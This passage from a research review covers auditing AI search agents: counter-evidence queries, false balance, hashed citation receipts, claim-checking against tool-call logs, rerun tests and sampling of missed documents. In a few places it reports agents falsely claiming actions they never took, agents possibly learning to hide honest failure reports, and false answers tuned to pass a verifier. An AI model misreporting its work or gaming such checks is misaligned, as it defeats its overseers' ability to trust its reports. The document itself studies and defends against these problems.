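Always running the challenge query gained almost 11 points over the first answer. From Du's counts, it corrected 154 wrong answers and made 44 right answers wrong. But the query for a diagnosed gap, which wasn't designed to refute anything, did better, so the gain doesn't depend on trying to refute the answer.

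The adaptive system, which could keep its answer, edit its evidence or run one of three searches, did no better than the fixed challenge search and used about 50% more computing time. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a fixed rule. The system's verifier chose among the first answer, an intermediate answer and the final one, and it lowered accuracy by 8.11 points when the actions were kept the same. Across three trained versions of the system, it replaced 323 correct answers with wrong ones and corrected 74 wrong ones. These figures come from one small verifier, but an operator who adds a second model to judge the counter-evidence should first measure how often it overrules a correct answer.

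*CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) revises answers more cautiously. It drafts a short answer from up to five web snippets, then searches again with the draft answer added to the question. For questions about people, places, dates and numbers, it also searches for the draft answer alone. These follow-up searches can return support as easily as contradiction, so they aren't strictly challenge queries. A model then decides whether to keep or revise the draft, and simple code rejects any revision that lacks a snippet containing at least part of the new answer.

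The second step raised the system's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with one correct answer each, from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. In the Claude run, it helped on 180 questions and did harm on eight. In one success, the draft named Collin Roesler as the 2018 winner of an oceanography prize, and the second search found a list of winners that named Annick Bricaud. In one failure, the draft had the right date for the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding, 10 May 1999, but a noisy timeline led the model to change the year to 2000.

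Huang and Deng also tested whether adding the draft answer to the query mattered. On 300 questions from HotpotQA, a second pass with only the original question scored the same as the full system, 76.0% with Claude and 71.7% with GPT-5. This is weak evidence that the query's wording doesn't matter, because the second pass had little new to find. Each question in that version of HotpotQA comes with about ten paragraphs, and the first pass already kept up to ten.

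GLM-5's 30-point gain is probably still the best evidence that looking for contradictions helps, but Xiao and Yu didn't test an instruction that merely told the agent to search again.

### Giving the challenge to a separate agent

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds the search for counter-evidence into the software that runs the agent. At regular checkpoints, a separate agent tries to refute each of the searching agent's candidate answers by looking for contradictions. This second agent starts without the first one's history, which may help with the reluctance to change course. For each candidate, it returns a verdict (reject, survive or uncertain), the conditions that the candidate fails, the conditions still unresolved, the evidence, and suggested queries.

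In one run, the searching agent had settled on Alibaba as the company described in the question. The report showed that Alibaba's listing year and its finance chief's background and appointment date didn't fit. The searching agent then moved on to VNET, which was correct.

With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, this arrangement raised the average score on five search benchmarks by 3.7 points, from 51.8 to 55.5. However, the score on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, fell from 65.0 to 62.1. The largest rise came on WideSearch-en, which tests how many facts an agent can collect and has little to do with eliminating wrong candidates. An operator can impose the required challenge with a gateway, without training the model. Training the model to work with the refuting agents' reports raised the average by another 9.2 points, to 64.7. Removing those agents from the trained system lowered it to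 52.8.

### False balance

A search for counter-evidence will usually find some, even when the evidence is lopsided. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one of them. If twenty good trials had shown that Velorin prevents strokes, a search using the challenge template might still return one badly run trial that found no effect. An answer that gave each side a paragraph would then mislead readers.

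Requiring a mix of supporting and opposing documents can bring answers closer to neutral on average. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used software that classifies retrieved documents by stance and passes the model two in favour, two against and one neutral. They added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection and asked 210 controversial questions, scoring each answer +1 for in favour, −1 for against and 0 for neutral. When they added the largest number of documents in favour, the quota moved the average score from +0.37 to +0.15. When they added the largest number against, it moved the average from −0.33 to +0.04. Adding an instruction to avoid bias brought both averages to about +0.02.

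Maximal marginal relevance, which selects documents for variety, was a poor substitute for the quota when the added documents were on the "against" side. It let through slightly fewer of them than the quota did, but still left the average at −0.15. Documents can differ in wording and argument and still all take the same side.

Yang and colleagues designed the quota for questions with no accepted answer, where an average near zero is a reasonable goal. On a settled question, pulling the average towards zero would be an error. The quota also depends on software that recognises a document's stance, and for roughly a quarter of the questions the software misclassified at least one of the five documents it passed on.

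Some evidence suggests that models resist false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who voiced scepticism about science, and none of them retreated from the consensus. Llama asserted it about three times as strongly. But a user's doubtful remark is a different kind of pressure from a contrary document that the agent has just retrieved, so the result is only limited reassurance that required searches won't lead to false balance.

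### One-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence

An agent can also make the reverse mistake, finding evidence on both sides and reporting only one side. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) isolated this error from search failures by giving models each claim along with evidence that human annotators had already collected. The models could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. A panel of three models gave one-sided verdicts on 18.7% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. Four newer models, tested individually, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of them.

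The prompt had included detailed instructions on when to answer "conflicting", a warning against reducing such cases to one side, and three examples. When the prompt only named the four options, the newer models gave one-sided verdicts on roughly 60% of the claims.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people, with a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel left out that qualification and answered "refuted" with 96% confidence. An agent makes a similar mistake if its answer on Velorin leaves out the qualification about earlier strokes.

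The models could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each of the newer models whether the same evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict, with a quotation from each side, in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. For the other two models, the check wasn't reliable enough to interpret. All these rates depend on the dataset's "conflicting" labels, and nobody has measured how consistently annotators apply that label.

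Three of the four models gave fewer one-sided verdicts when asked to list the evidence on each side first. In the strongest model, though, most of the improvement came from calling evidence conflicting more often in general, even when all of it supported one side. A step that guards against cherry-picking can therefore produce false balance, and an operator who adds one should measure both errors.

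### What a rule can require

A policy can require the agent to send a challenge query, open some of the results and report the outcome. For the first step, the gateway sets the query from a template as soon as the agent has a draft answer, then confirms that the search ran without an error. This addresses the failure of the two GPT models, as long as the template doesn't just repeat the user's suggestion.

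The second step needs a simpler test than the one in the experiments, which relied on Xiao and Yu knowing which documents opposed the planted answer. A gateway doesn't have that information, but it can require the agent to open, for example, the first three results of the challenge query. Under this rule, Qwen3-Next, which often retrieved counter-evidence without opening it, would have to read at least some of it.

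The agent should then report the query, the database, the number of results, the pages it opened and the strongest contrary finding. The reports in FALCA are a good model because they separate what the evidence refutes from what remains unresolved. For Velorin, a report might state that the challenge query found no trial that failed to show an effect, and that one trial finished two years ago but has no published results. Where contrary evidence exists, the report should give its amount and quality. This protects against false balance better than a quota does, because a reader can tell one weak trial from twenty good ones.

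The gateway has to accept "nothing found" as a result. If it released only answers that came with an objection, agents would learn to exaggerate weak objections. But an empty result is still poor evidence that the answer is right, since studies that find no effect may never appear in the database.

A rule that requires a search for counter-evidence cannot make the agent weigh the evidence well. MiniMax could send the query, open the document, report it accurately and still give the wrong answer. The gateway also cannot detect whether the query had a real chance of finding something, which takes a separate test of the search. But if the report names the contrary trial and links to it, a reader who doubts the answer can open the trial and decide whether the agent dismissed it too quickly.

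## How is a sentence in the answer traced back to the passage behind it?

The agent's answer reads "Velorin reduces the risk of stroke by 25%" and cites a journal article. The log shows that an agent opened this article in call 5. These two records don't prove that the sentence came from the article. The citation links the sentence to a document and the log links a run to its calls, but neither links the sentence to the run.

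Suppose a hospital runs the agent twice. In the first run, the agent reads only the press release and writes the sentence. In the second, it reads the journal article and writes something more careful. The operator then publishes the first run's sentence with the second run's citation and log. Every integrity check passes because the article exists, it contains the stroke counts, and nobody has altered the log, even though the agent had not seen the article when it wrote the sentence.

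The same mismatch can arise by accident. Software that shortens an answer may move a sentence away from its footnote, or a journal may correct an article after the agent has read it, so the link leads to a different text from the one the agent read.

### Building a receipt for one sentence

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, close this gap with a joint receipt, which ties one claim to its position in the answer, the passage it cites, the version of the document and the calls that came before it. The recorder combines these parts in a single hash:

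D = H(label ‖ E ‖ h ‖ a ‖ R ‖ M)

The label is a fixed text that marks the hash as a receipt. For the Velorin sentence, the other parts might look like this, with characters counted from zero.

| Part | What it fixes | For the Velorin sentence |
|---|---|---|
| E | Every event up to the answer, in order | Hash of the eight calls (events 0 to 7) and the answer (event 8) |
| h | The wording of the claim | Hash of "Velorin reduces the risk of stroke by 25%." |
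| a | The position of the claim | Event 8, text field, characters 0 to 42 |
| R | The cited passage | Hash of a reference to the article, characters 5,210 to 5,298, with the quoted text |
| M | The state of the source | Hash of a list that identifies the article's version and the agent's permission to read it |

The quoted text is "Strokes occurred in 60 of 2,000 patients given Velorin and in 80 of 2,000 given placebo." An auditor checks the receipt in three steps.

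1. Cut characters 0 to 42 out of event 8 and compare them with the published sentence.
2. Cut characters 5,210 to 5,298 out of the saved version of the article and compare them with the quotation.
3. Recompute the hash of the events and the joint hash, and compare both with the receipt.

If the hospital's operator had attached the receipt from the second run, the check would fail at step 1 because that run's answer contains a different sentence. The match has to be exact, so the check also fails if an editor changes "reduces" to "cuts" before publication.

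All of this depends on the recorder, the software that runs the agent and logs what it sees, which Hu and colleagues assume is trustworthy. The recorder computes the hashes only after the agent has answered, so an operator who controls it could build a new, consistent receipt for any sentence and any passage. To rule that out, the auditor would also need an outside checkpoint and evidence from the source.

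### Swapping claims, passages and runs

To test the design, Hu and colleagues took valid receipts and changed one connection at a time, for example by attaching a receipt to another claim or replacing the cited passage. They made ten kinds of change, 128 times each, and the checks detected 1,275 of the 1,280. The checks also wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. The paper doesn't explain the misses or the false rejections, even though comparing hashes should produce neither.

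The comparison with a system that has a citation and a log but no joint hash is more informative. The figures are the share of changes each system detected.

| What was swapped | Citation and log kept separately | Both marked with the same run number | Joint receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | 18.0% | 22.7% | 99.2% |
| The evidence | 73.4% | 75.8% | 100% |
| The run | 63.3% | 94.5% | 99.2% |
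| The document version | 68.8% | 71.1% | 100% |

A shared run number is a simple fix that exposes most swaps between runs. It does little to expose swapped claims, because two sentences from the same answer have the same run number. Checking the claim's position catches most of those. When the researchers removed that check from the joint receipt, detection of swapped claims fell from 99.2% to 3.1%, while detection of every other kind of swap stayed the same.

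Receipts add little storage or delay, since each takes up 1,876 bytes and checking one while the agent runs takes about half a millisecond. The agents had the same success rate, 71.4%, with and without receipts.

### A valid receipt for a false claim

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues started from 16 valid receipts and damaged each in nine ways, such as altering the quotation, shifting the character positions or reordering the events. The software rejected all 144 damaged receipts. However, it accepted all 16 receipts when the researchers gave each one a claim that shared words with its source but that the source did not support.

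Those 16 claims passed because the basic version tests support by counting words. It accepts a claim if the passage contains it word for word, or if at least half of the claim's distinct words appear in the passage. The sentence about a 25% reduction shares only "Velorin" and "of" with the Velorin passage, two of its eight words, so the rule rejects it even though the calculation is correct. If the agent had instead written that strokes occurred in 80 of 2,000 patients given Velorin and in 60 of 2,000 given placebo, the rule would have accepted the claim because every word is in the passage, even though it reverses the result of the trial.

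The software therefore reports integrity and support as separate results. A valid receipt shows that the agent produced the sentence in that run and attached the passage to it, but not that the passage supports the sentence.

Hu and colleagues also built a stricter support checker. In addition to the word count, it requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and it rejects the claim if the claim contains one of a listed pair of opposites and the passage contains the other. They compared it with other methods on 384 claim-passage pairs. Two people labelled each pair without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. The last column comes from a further test on kinds of error the researchers had not used when setting up the checkers.

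| Method | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted, new kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt alone | 99.0% | 93.8% | – |
| Word count | 88.5% | 32.3% | 34.9% |
| Model trained to judge whether one text follows from another | 87.0% | 14.6% | 15.6% |
| Language model as judge | 88.5% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Stricter checker | 85.4% | 7.3% | 9.4% |

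The stricter checker made the fewest false acceptances and took a fraction of a millisecond per pair, against 0.73 seconds for the language model. A stronger language model might make fewer false acceptances than the checker. The checker also wrongly accepts the reversed Velorin claim, because all the claim's numbers are in the passage, though attached to the wrong groups, and none of the checker's 23 pairs of opposites applies. Fifteen of those pairs are colours, and none matches "increases" with "reduces". The checker again rejects the correct sentence because the figure 25 isn't in the passage. If the agent reworded the sentence as "Velorin cuts strokes by 25%" and cited the press release, which uses those words, the sentence would pass. A checker of this kind can therefore lead an agent to cite the press release instead of the trial report.

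The stricter checker's false alarms matter more in ordinary use than the table suggests, because about half of the test claims were unsupported. If only 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, the checker would catch about 93 of them but also reject about 131 of the 900 supported claims, so more than half of its rejections would be mistaken. It is therefore better suited to choosing which sentences a person should read than to blocking an answer automatically.

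The check can also fail because of which passages the agent cites. The sentence saying that every patient had already had a stroke lies outside the quotation (characters 5,210 to 5,298), so a checker that sees only the quotation can't tell that the answer claims too much. When a claim cites several passages, the software accepts it if any one of them supports it. An agent could therefore cite one trial that supports the claim and one that contradicts it, and the claim would still pass. An auditor should read at least the surrounding section of the article and every passage the claim cites.

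### From a conclusion back through its inputs

The 25% figure had to be calculated from two counts, so no single passage supports it. The AuditWeave library can represent that calculation. Nakrani defines six types of event in it: a source, a retrieval, a data transformation, an inference by a model, a decision, and an attestation by a human reviewer. Each event lists the earlier events it depended on.

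A reviewer starts from the conclusion and follows these links backwards. For the Velorin sentence, the software could return this trail:

- **Source:** the journal article, identified by its hash
- **Retrieval:** the passage with the stroke counts
- **Transformation:** 60 in 2,000 against 80 in 2,000, a 25% reduction
- **Inference:** the model's draft
- **Decision:** "Velorin reduces the risk of stroke by 25%"

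Each event takes one line, and the software also reports whether the chain of hashes still verifies. The reviewer can quickly check the division, which no word-matching rule could do. In the worst case Nakrani measured, each of 100,000 events depended on the one before it, and tracing the last event to its origins took about 0.11 seconds.

He also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 randomised trials, and the software detected every change. The deletions presumably didn't include the last event, because a hash chain can't show that its last event is missing.

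The trail is only as accurate as the links that the developer's code declares. If the code links the answer to the journal article but not to the press release that the model also read, the trail omits a source that may have influenced the answer. If the code links the answer to everything the model read, the trail is complete but doesn't show which page mattered. Joint receipts are more precise because they point to the characters the agent cited, but they don't show the intermediate calculation. An operator could use both, with a receipt for each sentence and a trail for any figure the agent calculated.

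### Checking what the agent claims to have done

Some sentences in an answer describe the agent's own work, such as "I saved the trial data to velorin.csv." No passage supports a sentence like this, and only the record of calls can show whether it is true. An early version of o3 made such statements when it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

The software in *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) compares such statements with receipts for the agent's tool calls before the user sees the reply. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. A proxy outside the agent's process signs a receipt for every call and records whether the tool succeeded, the tool reported an error, the server refused the request before running it, or the server crashed midway.

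After the agent drafts a reply, a small classifier looks for clauses in which the agent claims to have completed an action. It skips negations, conditional sentences and quotations. Ordinary code then searches for a signed receipt of a successful call that matches the type of action, the number of actions claimed, and any file, address or identifier in the sentence. A receipt for saving "strokes.csv" would not support a claim about "velorin.csv". If nothing matches, the software marks the clause and produces a retry prompt for the agent.

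On a benchmark of 250 replies, the software was right 93.2% of the time. It flagged 118 of 122 unfounded claims and wrongly flagged 13 of 128 sound replies. Two larger language models acting as judges were right 86.8% and 86.4% of the time. The receipts helped mainly by reducing false alarms, since without them the classifier flagged 27% of the sound replies instead of 10%.

The software performed worse on 60 replies from agents using live tools. It still caught 25 of 26 false claims, but it also flagged 13 of 34 sound replies. Its overall accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 80% for the better judge. Six of the false alarms came from tools whose names it didn't recognise. In the other seven, the agent had honestly reported that it tried something and failed, and the software treated the first half of the sentence as a claim of success. Maxwell considers a false alarm a minor problem because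 it leads to only one retry. But if retries mostly follow honest reports of failure, an agent may learn to omit those reports, which are among the most useful things an auditor can read.

The software's classifier looks for actions that change something outside the model. A search changes nothing, so the classifier might let the claim "I searched the trial registry" pass unchecked, although an auditor of searches would particularly want to test it. The receipts already contain the information needed to do so.

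Epistemic Guard prevents the agent's own prose from being treated as evidence. If the agent saved its sentence about the 25% reduction to memory and retrieved it a week later as a source, the trail would lead back to the agent. Epistemic Guard therefore requires a signature on everything written to its long-term store and provides none for the model's own narration. In testing, it blocked all 100 unauthorised writes, half of them narration and half with forged keys.

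### Did the passage shape the answer?

A joint receipt can show that the agent opened the journal article before answering, which proves only that the article could have influenced the answer. The agent might have taken the 25% from the press release in call 3 or from its training data, and cited the article because a journal looks more respectable. A citation is faithful if the cited passage contributed to the claim, but a passage can support a claim without having contributed to it.

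If the article supports the sentence, a reader who wants to know whether Velorin works has little reason to care how the agent arrived at it. Human authors also look up references for things they already know. An auditor has more reason to care, because a citation that the agent adds afterwards conceals where the claim came from, so a flaw in the real source stays hidden. An agent that looks for a passage to fit a finished sentence will also tend to choose one that agrees with it and ignore the rest.

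The order of events can sometimes rule out a source. If the recorder saved a draft containing the 25% figure before the agent opened the article, the figure can't have come from the article. If the agent opened the article first, the figure may still have come from elsewhere, because an agent can read a document without using it, as MiniMax often did in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

One way to test whether an answer depends on a piece of evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. This is better than relying on the agent's own account of its sources, which is also inconclusive.

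### Removing a passage and running the model again

The technique is well developed for an agent's choice of action. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested several open-weight models on 450 tasks. In one example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice. Its prompt contains her address from a trusted directory, an old address from memory, and an untrusted note that names other recipients. The agent may choose the right address and still be sensitive to the note, but this would show only if the directory entry were missing.

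The researchers first kept a statement word for word the same and changed only the label that described its source as trusted or untrusted. Changing the label altered what the agent did in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. A competing statement labelled as trusted lowered the models' preference for the correct action, measured in log-odds, by 2.079. The same statement labelled as untrusted still lowered it by 1.098, so the untrusted label removed only about half of this effect.

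In the second test, the researchers compared what the agent did when it had the full context, when one piece of valid evidence was removed, and when the unauthorised competing material was removed as well. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent was right with the full context, wrong without the valid evidence, and right again once the competing material was also removed. A correct action can therefore hide the influence of unauthorised text. Liao and colleagues caution that these rates come from tasks designed to provoke the problem and don't estimate how often it happens in use. Independent annotators agreed with only 79% of the researchers' labels for which evidence was valid.

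Their experiments covered tools and arguments, not citations in an answer, but an auditor could apply the same method to the Velorin sentence if the recorder saved everything the model received before it wrote the answer. The auditor would first rerun the model several times on the unchanged record to see how much the answer varies by itself, then change 60 strokes to 70 in the journal passage and run it again. If the answer drops to a 12.5% reduction, the figure depended on the passage. If it stays at 25%, the figure probably came from the press release, the news story or training, and the auditor can remove the first two to test whether either was the source.

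Removing one passage at a time can give a misleading result when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the model's support for the 25% figure has a score of 0 with neither the article nor the press release, 2 with either of them, and 2 with both. Removing the article changes nothing, and neither does removing the press release, so each seems irrelevant. Removing both brings the score down to 0. Liao and colleagues measure this kind of dependence with an interaction term, which for two passages is:

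v(both) − v(article) − v(press release) + v(neither) = 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2

Here v is the score with only the named passages present. A negative term means the passages overlap, and zero means their effects add up. The researchers could calculate these terms exactly because each task had eight pieces of evidence, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Thirty passages would give more than a billion, so an auditor of a long search would have to remove passages in groups, perhaps all the pages that share an origin.

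Deleting the passage also leaves the model with an unusual prompt. If that passage was the only evidence, a changed answer may just be a guess. Changing a number in the passage is usually a cleaner test, because the model still has something to answer from and the auditor knows which new answer to expect.

Reruns are slow compared with checking hashes. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, reloading and checking a saved run took 1.31 milliseconds, while running the agent again took 16.88 seconds, roughly 13,000 times as long. An auditor would probably use reruns only for the few sentences that matter most. Rerunning only the final step also misses any influence the passage had on the search. If the press release led the agent to look for benefits, it has already affected which pages later queries returned, so the auditor would have to repeat the search from that point, ideally on a fixed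 collection. The auditor also needs the same version of the model, and providers retire old versions, so the test may no longer be possible if a dispute starts a year later.

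## How can an auditor test whether a search that followed the rules was also fair?

An agent can send the required challenge query, open the results, report them honestly and attach a valid receipt to every sentence, and still have almost no chance of finding the trial that would have changed its answer. Even without intent, this can happen if the query uses words that the contrary papers don't contain or goes to a database that doesn't hold them. The gateway can't detect this problem by checking the query's form.

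For an auditor's purposes, a search is fair if evidence against the answer was about as likely to turn up as evidence for it. That depends partly on documents the agent never retrieved, and *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that an auditor can't learn what the search missed by examining the retrieved documents more closely. Even if the auditor correctly labels every retrieved document as relevant or irrelevant, the labels would be the same whether none of the other documents in the collection were relevant or all of them were. The auditor therefore can't use the labels to set an upper limit on how much the search missed, and has to check documents outside the results.

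### A second search by the auditor

The simplest test is to search again. The auditor writes queries that the agent never saw, runs them on the same collection and compares the relevant documents they return with those the agent retrieved. If the auditor finds a trial in which Velorin had no effect, and the agent never retrieved that trial, the agent's search had a gap.

The comparison is informative only if both searches had similar limits. An auditor who spends a week on a question for which the agent had ten queries will almost certainly find more papers, and one who already knows the answer can search for its weak points. It is safer to fix the number of queries and the definition of a relevant paper beforehand. The test fails when both searchers lack the same piece of knowledge. If the unfavourable reports call Velorin only by its laboratory code and neither searcher knows the code,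 both searches will miss the reports and their results will agree.

### Estimating what both searches missed

Capture-recapture, which Theodoro used to estimate missing log entries, can also estimate how many relevant papers exist. If the agent found 40, the auditor found 30, and 20 of these appear in both lists, the estimated total is:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The agent therefore found about two thirds.

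The two lists contain 50 different papers, so the simple formula implies that ten more are in neither. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) shows that widely used estimates are often too low and, when quoted alone, don't indicate their accuracy. The paper's exact formula for searches that each stop at a set number of papers gives about 13 missed papers here, with a standard deviation of 7. One standard deviation either way puts the agent's share between about 57% and 72%.

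The method assumes that all papers are equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. A shared search engine violates both assumptions. Suppose there are 90 relevant papers, but the engine that both parties use indexes only 60 of them. The counts could still be 40, 30 and 20, giving an estimate of 60, even though the agent found only 44% of the relevant papers. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count disease cases from overlapping registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that such dependence makes estimates too low, and recommends at least three sources, because two can't reveal the dependence. An auditor could use a different search engine and then a third method, such as following the citations in papers already found.

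Other mistakes make the estimate too high. An auditor who deliberately searches where the agent didn't will get a small overlap and an inflated total. Irrelevant papers in the agent's list also inflate the total. If eight of the agent's 40 papers are irrelevant, the auditor's list won't contain them, and the correct estimate is 32 × 30 / 20 = 48. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this error in the computer code of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They used text matching to estimate how often files used definitions from other files. Only 81.8% of the matches were correct, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number, as expected from the algebra (1/0.818 = 1.22).

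A reasonable total can also hide a slant, so the auditor should estimate supporting and contrary papers separately. The same 60 papers might divide like this:

| Papers | Agent found | Auditor found | Both found | Estimated total | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 36 | 20 | 18 | 40 | 90% |
| Contrary | 4 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 67% |

The gap between 90% and 20% is directly relevant to whether the search was fair. But an overlap of two papers is very small, and Webster and Kemp's formula can't be used unless the lists share at least three. The 20% is therefore enough to justify an investigation but shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

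### Sampling the rejected pile

Lawyers have tested searches this way for years. In US lawsuits, each side searches its own files for relevant documents and hands them over, and the opponent can't see what the search missed. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, the two sides had agreed to search by keyword but not on how to check the result. The federal court in northern Illinois defined the null set as the documents that a search doesn't return or that reviewers mark as irrelevant. Elusion is the fraction of the null set that is relevant. The court found it reasonable and proportionate to estimate elusion from a random sample, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), that takes a sample of 2,399 documents.

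Such sampling exposed a failed search in a Delaware case, *WorkCo, Inc. v. LiquiFi, Inc* (2025). LiquiFi had reviewed more than 12,000 documents, mostly found with search terms, and produced 332. Sampling later showed that the search terms had done about as well as picking documents at random, and that the 332 were less than 4% of the relevant documents. New lawyers replaced the search with one that combined tested terms, metadata and machine learning, and LiquiFi produced 8,267 relevant documents. Based on a sample of the unreviewed files, the new search found an estimated 88% to 98% of the relevant documents. The court's discovery magistrate concluded that nobody would have known about the original failure without testing and sampling.

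A low elusion rate can still be misleading when relevant documents are rare. *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (Favro, 2023), an order in a patent case, describes a company that sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of only 0.08%. But the null set had since grown to 662,502 documents, so the rate implied about 530 missed documents, roughly ten times the 54 that the company had just produced. One additional query containing two people's names then returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

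Favro took this as a reason to doubt the sample's reliability. But a random sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of those 28 documents. Random sampling can estimate how much a search missed, but it is a poor way to find particular documents.

To use the test on an agent, the auditor needs a rejected pile to sample from. Nobody can list every page on the live web that a search didn't return, but a database or a snapshot has a definite pile. Suppose 3,000 database records mention Velorin and the agent retrieved 50. The auditor draws 300 of the other 2,950 at random, and experts find no contrary evidence in them. When a sample of n documents contains no hits, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is:

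1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 the limit is about 1%, so as many as 29 contrary records could remain. To rule out as few as three, an auditor would have to read about 1,860 records. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no valid method can avoid this kind of increase in the amount of reading, even one that chooses each document in light of the earlier results. The test is therefore good at detecting wholesale omissions but likely to miss the absence of one decisive trial.

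The guarantee also assumes that the experts label every sampled record correctly and that nobody changes the search after seeing the labels. An operator may use the misses to improve its query templates, but the auditor then needs a fresh sample to test the revised templates.

### Planting known counter-evidence

An auditor can avoid the problem of unknown documents by building a test collection, adding documents with contrary findings, and counting how often the agent's challenge queries retrieve them. Software researchers have tested inspections in a similar way. Takamatsu and colleagues describe experiments in which each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, so the researchers could compare the estimated number of defects with the true number.

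If an auditor plants 40 documents containing counter-evidence and the agent's queries retrieve 22, the queries missed 45% of them. Even if the queries retrieve all 40, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%, according to the formula for samples with no observed misses.

The result applies to real searches only if the planted documents resemble real counter-evidence. An auditor who writes them will probably use phrases such as "no effect", which the challenge template already contains, so the template will look better than it is. Papers from published systematic reviews are more realistic, because reviewers found them with broader searches. But the model may have read them in training and may search for them by title. The operator must not see the planted documents in advance, since it could add their vocabulary to the template and improve the score without improving other searches.

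### Spot checks of past runs

Auditing every run is usually too expensive, but a small random sample can detect a common problem. If 5% of runs break a rule, the probability that 60 randomly chosen runs include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If all 60 sampled runs comply, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs break the rule. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 sampled runs, all compliant. The required sample size is almost the same whether the operator has carried out ten thousand runs or ten million.

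The calculation fails if the operator can predict which runs the auditor will choose. To prevent this, the operator can first commit to a full list of runs, and the auditor can then choose from it using a public random number generated afterward. The operator could still leave runs off the list, which is the same problem of missing records.

The auditor also has to recognise a breach. A missing challenge query is obvious, but deciding whether one was too weak takes judgement. If reviewers notice only half of the breaches, the probability of finding at least one in a sample of 60 runs falls from 95% to 78%, and the auditor needs about 120 runs to restore it to 95%.

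A sample drawn from all runs can miss a slant that affects only a few topics. Suppose 2% of an operator's runs concern its sponsor's products, and half of those are slanted. Then 1% of all runs are slanted, and a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one. A sample of 60 drawn only from runs about the sponsor's products would almost certainly include many.

### Running the agent again

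An auditor who repeats a run will rarely get the same result. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and providers update their models. Live search results change, and tiny numerical differences can reorder documents with nearly equal scores. The auditor therefore needs a rule for how much difference to accept.

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested two such rules on a small artificial workflow in which Claude Sonnet 5 answers questions. The checker repeats a recorded step several times and measures how far the recorded answer is from each new one, using the cosine similarity of their vectors. The first rule accepts the record if the median distance is below a fixed threshold of 0.608. This threshold was tested on questions that were not used to set it, and it accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected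 104 of 105 pairs that answered different questions.

It failed when the recorded answer addressed the right question but was false and stated confidently. The table shows how often each rule gave the correct verdict.

| Recorded answer | Fixed threshold, one rerun | Fixed threshold, five reruns | Threshold set by the five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Taken from another question | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
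| False answer to the same question | 3 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer tuned to pass the last rule | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

More reruns didn't help the fixed threshold because they only made the distance measurement more precise, and these false answers were close to the true ones. One recorded answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles and got their dates wrong, but its distance from a correct rerun was only 0.115. Vector similarity mostly reflects what a text is about, and both answers were about the same battles.

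The second rule sets a new threshold for each case. It accepts the recorded answer only if that answer's median distance from the reruns is no more than one standard deviation above the average distance between the reruns. If the reruns nearly agree, the recorded answer has to be close to them too. This rule needs enough reruns to estimate the spread. With three instead of five, it rejected three of the 15 honest answers. It also accepted about a third of the false ones.

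A rerun that reaches the same conclusion is weak evidence of fairness, because an agent that always searches for benefits will do so again. Reruns are more useful for exposing an operator that made ten attempts and published its favourite. Readers should know if the published conclusion appears in only four of 20 reruns.

An auditor can learn more from reruns by changing the wording of the question. One run could ask why Velorin prevents strokes and another why it doesn't, with everything else held constant. If the two runs retrieve different trials, the wording is affecting what the search finds.

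### DeepTRACE and one-sided answers

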